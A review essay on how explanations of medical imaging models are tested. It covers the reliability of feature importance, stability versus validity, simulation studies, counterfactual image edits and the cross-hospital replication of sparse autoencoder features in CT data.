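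But the relationship did not hold across types of model. For cognition, linear ridge regression was more accurate than kernel ridge regression (0.25 against 0.16), but its Pattern scores were less reliable (0.68 against 0.75). So a researcher choosing between types of model can't use accuracy as a measure of reliability, or the reverse.

Explanations can also be highly reliable when the model predicts very weakly. In the mental health result, a correlation of 0.07 means the model explains about 0.5% of the variation between children, but its Pattern scores had an ICC of 0.53. This may be partly because the Pattern method multiplies the original weights by the covariances between features, which are similar in any two large samples.

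If all the connections mostly follow one common pattern, for instance because of head movement, the Pattern scores will follow it whatever the model predicts, and only their sign can vary. If the scores to be predicted were random, the two halves would then have the same sign half the time, with an ICC near 1, and opposite signs the rest of the time, with an ICC near −1. The average would be zero, but a single split could make the Pattern scores look highly reliable. Tian and Zalesky's results varied a lot between splits. For fluid intelligence, a measure of reasoning, the Pattern scores from ridge regression had an average ICC of 0.18 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Researchers therefore need many splits and a comparison with shuffled scores, which Tian and Zalesky included.

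### New hospitals

When one archive is split in half at random, both halves contain the same hospitals and scanners. Chen and colleagues set a harder test by keeping each scanning site in one half. They merged 21 sites into ten groups and used all 126 ways of dividing the groups into two sets of five. Their reliabilities therefore also apply to new sites, although the sites in the study had agreed on common scanning protocols, which ordinary hospitals rarely do.

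Training networks at separate hospitals matters because some shortcuts repeat in every other test. Watson and colleagues cite a pneumonia model that recognised the hospital, for example from a metal token that staff placed on the patient before the X-ray. Recognising the hospital helped it predict pneumonia, which was more common at some hospitals than others. Networks retrained on the pooled images would probably all learn to use the token, and so would networks trained on two random halves of those images. But if every X-ray at one hospital has the same token, a network trained only at that hospital gains nothing from it.

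Researchers can therefore train one model per hospital and compare the most important features. If the models disagree, the cause could also be different patients or small samples. To estimate how much disagreement arises by chance, researchers can first train models on two random halves of one hospital's data and measure the overlap. Suppose these models share seven of their ten most important features, but models from different hospitals, trained on equally large samples, share only three. Chance alone would then be unlikely to explain the difference.

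### Equally good models with different features

Importance rankings can also change with the type of model. *Evaluation of the dependence of radiomic features on the machine learning model* (Demircioğlu, 2022) combined eight feature selection methods with eight classifiers on each of 14 public radiomics datasets, giving 64 models per dataset. About 57% of the models did not differ significantly in AUROC from the best model on the same dataset.

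Small datasets can reveal only large differences between models, so models that are not significantly different may not be equally good. On a brain tumour dataset with 138 patients, where the best AUROC was 0.67, 61 of the other 63 models were statistically similar to the best. On a prostate cancer dataset with 260 patients and a best AUROC of 0.98, only nine were. Still, a researcher with the brain tumour data would have no good statistical reason to prefer the top model's features to those of the 61 similar models.

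Demircioğlu then compared the features that the similar models had selected:

| Comparison | Average | Range across datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Same selection method, different cross-validation folds | 0.58 | 0.35–0.84 |
| Best model and statistically similar models | 0.19 | 0.02–0.42 |
| Correlation between the values of the selected features | 0.71 | 0.40–0.92 |

The first two rows are correlations between selections, so 0.19 does not mean that 19% of the features were the same. If two models each select k of d features and share m of them, the correlation is

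(m/k − k/d) / (1 − k/d)

When each model selects 16 of 1,000 features, a value of 0.19 corresponds to about three shared features. The last row is higher because Demircioğlu compared each selected feature with the most similar one in the other model's selection, and different features can carry similar information.

Small differences in the data can produce such disagreement. Suppose the volumes of the left and right hippocampus have a correlation of 0.95, and their true correlations with the diagnosis are 0.41 and 0.40. In a sample of 100 patients, the right side will appear the stronger predictor about 36% of the time. With 2,600 patients, this falls to about 4%. A method that keeps only one of the two, as the LASSO may, will give the other no weight despite this tiny difference.

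Correlation between features does not make every disagreement harmless. A correlation of 0.71 means that two features share only about half of their variation, and the rest could reflect differences in biology or noise. Demircioğlu found that models agreed more on datasets with a higher AUROC, which suggests that some of the disagreement comes from weak signals. He concludes that proposing biomarkers from a single model's features is misleading. Researchers could instead report groups of correlated features that several good models use.

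### Does stable mean valid?

The best case for treating stability as evidence comes from *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026). The study compared seven computed measures of heatmap quality across eight explanation methods, using brain MRI from UK Biobank and an Alzheimer's archive. One of the measures, the Robustness score, is how stable the heatmaps are when researchers retrain the network from different random starting weights.

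The researchers compared the seven measures with three clinical standards: local differences in brain tissue, associations with the volumes of brain regions, and radiologists' assessments. Only Robustness did well throughout, and the researchers propose it as a proxy for clinical validity. Many common measures barely correlated with the clinical standards, and the design of the network often affected the scores more than the quality of the explanation did.

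This does not contradict Kowsar and colleagues, who used "robustness" for stability when noise is added to the image. The new score would also be practical, because it needs no outlines drawn by radiologists. But all three clinical standards measure agreement with anatomy or experts' judgement. A method that highlights the ventricles in every task can achieve such agreement regardless of what the network relied on, and its maps would also be stable across training runs.

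An edge detector is the extreme case. It gives exactly the same map after every retraining, but the map contains no information about the label. Chen and colleagues give a similar example for linear models: a very strong penalty on large weights pushes every weight to zero, so the weights are perfectly reliable and completely uninformative. They also prove the general rule for an importance score:

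average squared error = (true value − average estimate)² + variance of the estimates

Reliability concerns only the variance of a method's scores, so a more reliable method can be less accurate. Suppose a region's true importance is 0.5. A method that always scores it 0.1 has no variance, but its squared error is 0.16. A method that scores it 0.3 half the time and 0.7 the other half has more variance, but its squared error is only 0.04.

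An unstable ranking can also come from a sound model. For cognition, Chen and colleagues found an ICC of 0.76 for Pattern scores but 0.01 for a version of permutation importance, both calculated from the same random forests. Each forest could use at most 1,500 of the 87,571 connections, so chance largely determined which of many similar connections it used. *Beyond fingerprinting* (Finn and Rosenberg, 2021) makes a related argument about brain measurements, recommending those that predict behaviour over those that are merely reliable.

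Researchers can measure how much of the stability comes from the images and the method by repeating the test with shuffled labels, using a new shuffle for each training run. Suppose the heatmaps of networks trained on real labels have an average rank correlation of 0.80. If the correlation is 0.78 with shuffled labels, the stability is almost entirely due to the images and the method. If it is 0.10, the real labels make the heatmaps more alike. The comparison could overstate the labels' role, however, because networks that memorise random labels differ more from one another. Networks that rely on a shortcut such as a chest tube would also produce this result.

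## Can an explanation be tested by what it predicts about new images?

A heatmap can be stable because of the anatomy or the explanation method, so researchers also need a test that a stable but empty explanation would fail. They can use the explanation to forecast something about new images. "The model looks at the hippocampus" is too vague for this, because hardly any result would contradict it. A team could make it testable in five steps:

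1. Write it as a statement about images, such as "The model gives higher Alzheimer's scores to people with a smaller hippocampus".
2. Choose the measurement, for instance hippocampal volume divided by head size, calculated with a named program.
3. Set a pass mark, such as an AUROC of 0.75 for guessing from the volumes which people the model will call "patient".
4. Apply the rule to held-out scans that did not contribute to the explanation.
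5. Report the score, whether or not it reaches the pass mark.

The team should also compare the score with that of a simpler rule. The hippocampus shrinks with age, so if a rule using only age scored 0.74, a score of 0.75 would be little evidence that the model responds to the hippocampus.

In step 3 the team forecasts the model's output, but it could also try to forecast the diagnosis, which tests a different claim. If a model relies on chest tubes to detect a pneumothorax, the team can forecast its output at any hospital by checking for a tube. To forecast the diagnosis, the team would have to check for air around the lung, because a patient can have one without the other. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) notes that few user studies measure whether explanations help people predict the correct answer rather than the model's answer. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) used a third task, in which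 85 clinical participants judged whether an AI system's advice on chest X-rays was correct.

### Written explanations of a cancer model

In *From Explainable to Explained AI*, Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) define an explanation as a description in ordinary language that predicts a model's output on new samples. By this definition, a Grad-CAM heatmap is only a measurement. They tested an explanation of an open-source model that estimates risk in colorectal cancer from microscope slides. The model cuts each slide into small patches, and they studied the risk score it gives a single patch.

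Earlier analyses of the model suggested that it gives high scores to disorganised or fast-growing tumour, tumour that invades fat, and aggressive tumour borders, and low scores to better-organised tissue and organised groups of immune cells.

The researchers first looked for counterexamples by sliding the patch window across a slide, so that it gradually took in a feature named in the explanation. They report three examples:

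| Tissue entering the window | Expected change in risk score | Observed change |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy glands | Down | Up |
| Lymphocytes (a type of immune cell) | Down | Up |
| Fat cells among tumour cells | Up | Up |

The gland result was common on other slides, and the fat result was highly consistent. Lymphocytes lowered the score in many other places, so that part of the explanation is unreliable rather than simply backwards. The window contains only real tissue, a clear advantage over edited images. But as the window moves, it gains tissue on one side and loses tissue on the other, and either could change the score.

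For a larger test, the researchers hand-picked 132 patches from 15 randomly chosen slides. GPT-4o, a general-purpose vision-language model, described the tissue in each patch. It then used its description and a written explanation to predict whether the risk score would be high, medium-high, medium-low or low. The researchers reduced this prediction to high or low and compared it with the actual score from the model being explained. For a two-way prediction, the AUROC is the average of the shares of high-risk and low-risk patches predicted correctly, so 0.62 means an average of 62% across the two groups.

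They compared four explanations. The simple one was that tumour cells raise the score and lymphocytes lower it. Another reversed these two effects. An irrelevant one was that a camel raises the score and a cow lowers it, with a medium score if neither is present. The fourth was the detailed explanation from the earlier analyses. Because patches near the boundary between high and low are hard to forecast, the researchers also calculated results for patches with more extreme scores:

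| Explanation | All 132 patches | 81 patches with clearer scores | 29 patches with extreme scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow and camel | 0.55 ± 0.05 | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.60 ± 0.11 |
| Tumour and lymphocytes, reversed | 0.38 ± 0.06 | 0.31 ± 0.07 | 0.11 ± 0.07 |
| Tumour and lymphocytes | 0.62 ± 0.05 | 0.67 ± 0.07 | 0.77 ± 0.11 |
| Detailed | 0.62 ± 0.05 | 0.68 ± 0.06 | 0.79 ± 0.09 |

The cow-and-camel control shows that the procedure does not give every text a good score. GPT-4o found neither animal and chose almost at random between the two medium answers, so the AUROC stayed near 0.5.

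The reversed explanation rules out another possibility, that GPT-4o ignored the text and relied on its own knowledge that tumours are dangerous. If it had, its AUROC would have been above 0.5 with the reversed explanation too. Instead, the AUROCs were close to one minus those for the simple explanation. The match is less exact for the 29 extreme patches, but only about eight of those had low scores, so one of the eight can shift the AUROC by 0.06.

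The simple and detailed explanations scored practically the same, so there is no evidence that the extra details about fat, tumour borders and tissue organisation improved the forecasts. Schirris and colleagues suggest that a division into high and low is too coarse to show the difference. In one sliding-window example, the risk score rose from 6 to 11 as fat appeared among the tumour cells, but both explanations would already forecast "high". Their suggestion is plausible, and forecasting the exact score would test it.

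The experiment used only one model and a few patches. GPT-4o makes mistakes with medical images, so a low score could result from its errors rather than from a bad explanation. Hand-picked patches may also show the relevant features more clearly than typical ones. The target was the model's risk score, not survival, so even an AUROC of 1 would not have shown that lymphocytes protect patients.

The test of the four explanations also lacks an important comparison with GPT-4o given no explanation. It might have guessed "tumour means high risk" anyway. Its response to the reversed text shows that it follows instructions, but not that the correct text gave it any new information.

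### Forecasts with and without the explanation

In simulation tests, people or another model predict a classifier's output with and without an explanation. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested several explanation methods on text and tabular data. Participants saw 16 examples with the model's answers, then predicted its answers to 16 or 32 new cases. After studying explanations, they predicted the answers to the same new cases again. In another version, participants predicted how a change to a case would affect the model's answer.

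Accuracy with an explanation has to be judged against accuracy without one. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) quotes accuracies of 81.9% with LIME and 75.8% with Anchors, a method that explains an answer by a simple rule, both from the first version. People reached 70.7% with no explanation, so LIME added about 11 percentage points and Anchors only about five. The margins of error were between seven and nine points, so even the gain for LIME is uncertain.

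An explanation can also reveal the model's output. Anyone told "The model found pneumonia because of the cloudy area" can forecast the output without learning how the model works. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) handles this by checking whether the forecaster can name the output from the explanation alone. It calculates the gain in accuracy separately for explanations that reveal the output and those that do not, then averages the two gains.

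Suppose a forecaster gets 70 of 100 X-rays right without explanations and 90 with them. On the 80 X-rays whose explanations reveal the answer, the number correct rises from 56 to 76, a gain of 25 percentage points. On the other 20, it stays at 14. The adjusted gain is the average of the two groups' gains, which is 12.5 points instead of 20. The separate gains show that the explanations helped only when they contained the answer.

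A chest X-ray study has the same problem. In *WeNLEX*, Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026) built a system that writes explanations for a classifier's diagnoses. They used CheXagent, a vision-language model for chest X-rays, in place of a human forecaster. CheXagent matched the classifier 82.5% of the time with the X-ray alone, 88.8% with the X-ray and the explanation, and 90.5% with the explanation alone. Adding the X-ray to the explanation therefore did not improve CheXagent's predictions, as we would expect if the explanation named the diagnosis or strongly hinted at it. The system also wrote explanations only for conditions that the classifier had called present or possible, so a forecaster that always answered "yes" would apparently have scored close to 100%.

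In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked 118 members of the public to predict a pneumonia classifier's answers on 12 chest X-rays. One group saw heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation, another saw regions highlighted by LIME, and a third saw counterfactual images, which are versions of the X-ray altered to change the classifier's answer. The counterfactual group made the most accurate predictions. This is good evidence that counterfactuals helped more than the other two methods, but every group saw explanations, so the other two may have helped a little, had no effect or made predictions worse. Counterfactuals can also reveal the classifier's answer, because the altered version of an X-ray it calls "pneumonia" shows clearer lungs.

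A comparison without the explanation is just as important when doctors estimate the correct answer. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical models that compare images with learned typical examples, found only one study that tested such explanations with clinicians. Ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with its explanation too. The explanations raised their confidence, but some clinicians did worse with them than without. Without the second stage, any benefit from the prediction would have looked like a benefit from the explanation.

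### Changing the named structure

An explanation can predict a model's output well even if it names a feature the model doesn't use, because that feature may be correlated with one the model does use. If tumour tissue also stains darker, the explanation "tumour raises the score" will still predict the output of a model that responds only to darkness. Researchers can test for this by removing, adding or altering the named structure, leaving everything else unchanged, and comparing the change in output with a prediction made beforehand. They also need a control edit of similar size.

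Rio-Torto and colleagues removed structures from images by covering the area that each explanation described, as marked by CheXagent. The classifier changed its answer in 91.5% of cases. An earlier version of their system scored 94.7%, although its explanations were more repetitive and less like those of clinicians, so the test does not seem to measure the quality of the explanation very well. Covering an equally large area elsewhere, as Lotfinia and colleagues did, would show how often the classifier changes its answer regardless of what is covered.

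Altering a structure is harder but more specific. In *CPathOGen*, Singhal and Rai (2026) trained an image generator on 1.4 million patches of breast cancer tissue from 1,114 patients. A user can request larger cell nuclei, more immune cells or a brighter stain while keeping the other settings fixed. The original and altered patches are both synthetic, and the generator makes them from the same random starting noise, so they differ mainly in the requested feature.

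The researchers then checked the edits with three cell-counting programs, whose counts correlated at 0.91 to 0.95 with the numbers requested, compared with −0.03 for random real patches. For separate cell types the correlation was only 0.53 to 0.61, so edits to immune cells are less certain than edits to the total number of cells. The researchers chose among several generated images only by how well each one followed the request, ignoring the response of the model under test, so that they could not select the images that gave the results they wanted.

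They applied the edits to three classifiers of breast cancer subtype, each built on a different pretrained network. These are the shares of patches in which the predicted subtype changed:

| Pretrained network | Larger nuclei | More or fewer immune cells | Stain brightness | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.4% | 34.7% | 38.6% | 28.7% |
| CTransPath | 31.6% | 30.4% | 36.7% | 14.8% |
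| UNI2-h | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.1% | 15.4% |

Suppose a team had predicted that altering the nuclei would change a classifier's answer more often than altering the stain. The prediction would have failed for two classifiers and barely held for UNI2-h, the most accurate of the three. An explanation that mentioned only the nuclei would have left out the classifiers' sensitivity to stain.

Singhal and Rai summarise the results more favourably. They divide the average response to four biological edits by the average response to stain brightness and rotation, and get ratios from 1.07 to 1.28. But rotation had a weak effect, which lowers the average for the control edits. With stain brightness as the only control, the same data give ratios of 0.92, 0.79 and 0.92. The choice of control can therefore reverse the conclusion, so researchers should choose the control before they see any responses.

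In *SCALE*, Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) edit whole slides. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that turns the numerical summary of an image into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They call these features concepts and interpret each one by looking at the patches that activate it most strongly. They then choose a concept associated with the target class, such as disorganised glands for "tumour", and generate new patches with more of it.

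The researchers tested nine changes of class on 134 slides, and the probability of the target class generally rose as they edited more of the slide. The amount of editing needed varied widely. The probability passed 0.9 for one change between grades of prostate cancer after they edited about 1% of the tissue. For a change from HPV-negative to HPV-positive head and neck cancer, it passed 0.5 only after they edited half the tissue, and reached about 0.7 when they edited all of it. Editing the patches with the highest attention scores worked at least as well as editing random patches in all nine cases, which is some evidence that attention identified influential areas.

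The researchers' predictions about the direction of each change could have failed, but they were not very likely to, because the researchers had chosen each concept for its association with the target class in the model's attention-weighted data. In a stronger test, they would also add an unrelated concept to the same patches and predict that the probability would stay about the same.

### Unrealistic edits

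A serious objection to all such tests is that the model may respond to flaws in the edited image. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that generated tissue can contain artefacts and unrealistic textures or violate biological constraints, such as those on nuclear shape. Six pathologists preferred the images from Qin and colleagues to those of rival methods in 91.7% of blinded comparisons, but this shows only that the images looked more plausible than the alternatives. A classifier may also react to details that no pathologist would notice.

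Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, add that a generated counterfactual uses one black box to explain another. The edit may reflect what the generator learned about disease rather than what the classifier uses. Results from Mertes and colleagues support this concern. When they trained a generator only to turn healthy X-rays into pneumonia X-rays and back, its images changed the classifier's answer 38% of the time. When they also rewarded the generator for changing the answer, this rose to 95%.

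Kelly and colleagues change the classifier's label for a healthy-looking image without using a generator. They find a similar image that the classifier labels diseased, take the pixel values that mattered most to that label, and move a small area of the healthy-looking image towards those values until its label changes. On brain MRI, this changed the label for 85% of images within a limit on visual difference. They argue that the altered images do not need to look realistic because their purpose is to audit the classifier, not to simulate disease.

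If adding a grey smudge to a scan changes the classifier's answer from "no tumour" to "tumour", the classifier has a weakness, however odd the smudge looks. But the smudge does not show what the classifier relies on in ordinary scans. Testing a claim about those requires realistic edits, or real images that differ naturally in the feature named in the explanation. Searching for an edit that changes the answer also differs from testing an edit chosen beforehand. A search that is free enough in how it can alter the image will nearly always succeed, so its success is weak evidence for any particular explanation.

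### Carrying image concepts to other hospitals

To test a claim about disease, researchers must compare the feature with what happened to new patients. Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Glyph*. They applied sparse autoencoders to abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results from 14,652 patients at a Stanford hospital and obtained 4,285 features. They then tested whether each feature was associated with any of 141 diseases that doctors first recorded one to four years after the scan.

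This gave 604,185 combinations. With a Bonferroni correction, 4,463 associations passed, involving 397 features. The researchers then tested the same associations in three other groups of patients, counting one as reproduced if it was significant in the same direction after a more lenient correction:

| New patients | Associations tested | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 3,667 at the same hospital | 4,463 | 69.3% |
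| 17,224 at a community hospital | 4,463 | 74.3% |
| 6,085 at the Mayo Clinic | 3,109 | 54.7% |

(The Mayo Clinic test left out the laboratory features because few patients there had laboratory results.)

The researchers had already fixed the networks that process the data, the autoencoders, the list of diseases, and the associations and their directions at the first hospital. Data from the new patients could therefore have contradicted the claims, and for many associations they did. For comparison, the researchers ran the same search with ordinary diagnosis codes instead of the features. Only 49.1% of the associations this search found reproduced at the same hospital and 63.9% at the community hospital.

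One feature from the radiology reports represents a scarred liver with enlarged veins. An increase of one standard deviation in this feature was associated with 2.45 times the odds of later liver cancer in the original patients, and 2.55, 1.73 and 1.64 times the odds in the three new groups. The association was already well known, so it is a useful check on the method. The smaller effects at the other hospitals show that an estimate from the original patients alone is not enough to establish how strong the association is elsewhere.

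The percentages probably overstate the independent evidence. Many features reflect the same general illness, so their associations tend to succeed or fail together. The analysis also treated every scan as independent, although the Mayo Clinic group's 14,199 scans came from 6,085 patients. Treating repeat scans as independent can make p-values too small.

Holland and colleagues adjusted the associations for other possible causes, namely age, sex, race, body mass index, smoking, alcohol use and up to ten other features. Only 26.8% of the 4,463 associations remained significant in the original patients. Fluid in the abdomen, for example, lost 54 of its 68 associations. The associations were fixed in advance, but the researchers selected the ten features again in each group of patients, so the adjusted results at different hospitals do not come from exactly the same test. They also used inspection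 to choose a cut-off for excluding similar features, and the results were sensitive to that cut-off.

All the data came from existing records, and a disease first recorded two years after a scan may already have been present at the time of the scan. Holland and colleagues therefore call for studies that set diagnostic criteria in advance and then follow new patients.

A separate test covered the names of the features. A language model compared patients who strongly activated a feature with patients who did not, and described the difference in one sentence. It then used the description to sort 40 new patients, half of whom activated the feature. A description passed if at least 75% of the answers were right, which guessing would achieve about once in 500 attempts. At the original hospital, 88.6% of the features from radiology reports passed, but only 52.5% of those from CT images did.

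The language model evaluated the CT features using the accompanying reports, so a feature that radiologists rarely mention could fail even if it was real. One such feature was associated with later sepsis, and radiologists who looked at the scans found swollen, fluid-filled bowel. They proposed this description after seeing the images, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

The CT feature with the most associations, which has no agreed name, was associated with 96 of the 141 diseases, and 91, 93 and 73 of these associations reproduced in the three new groups. The researchers covered parts of 15 scans and found that the feature depended mainly on the liver, the spleen, nearby veins and the first part of the small intestine. It often occurred in people without a gallbladder, but gallbladder removal did not explain its associations with disease. The predictions about patients held up at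 three hospitals, although nobody yet knows what the feature represents.
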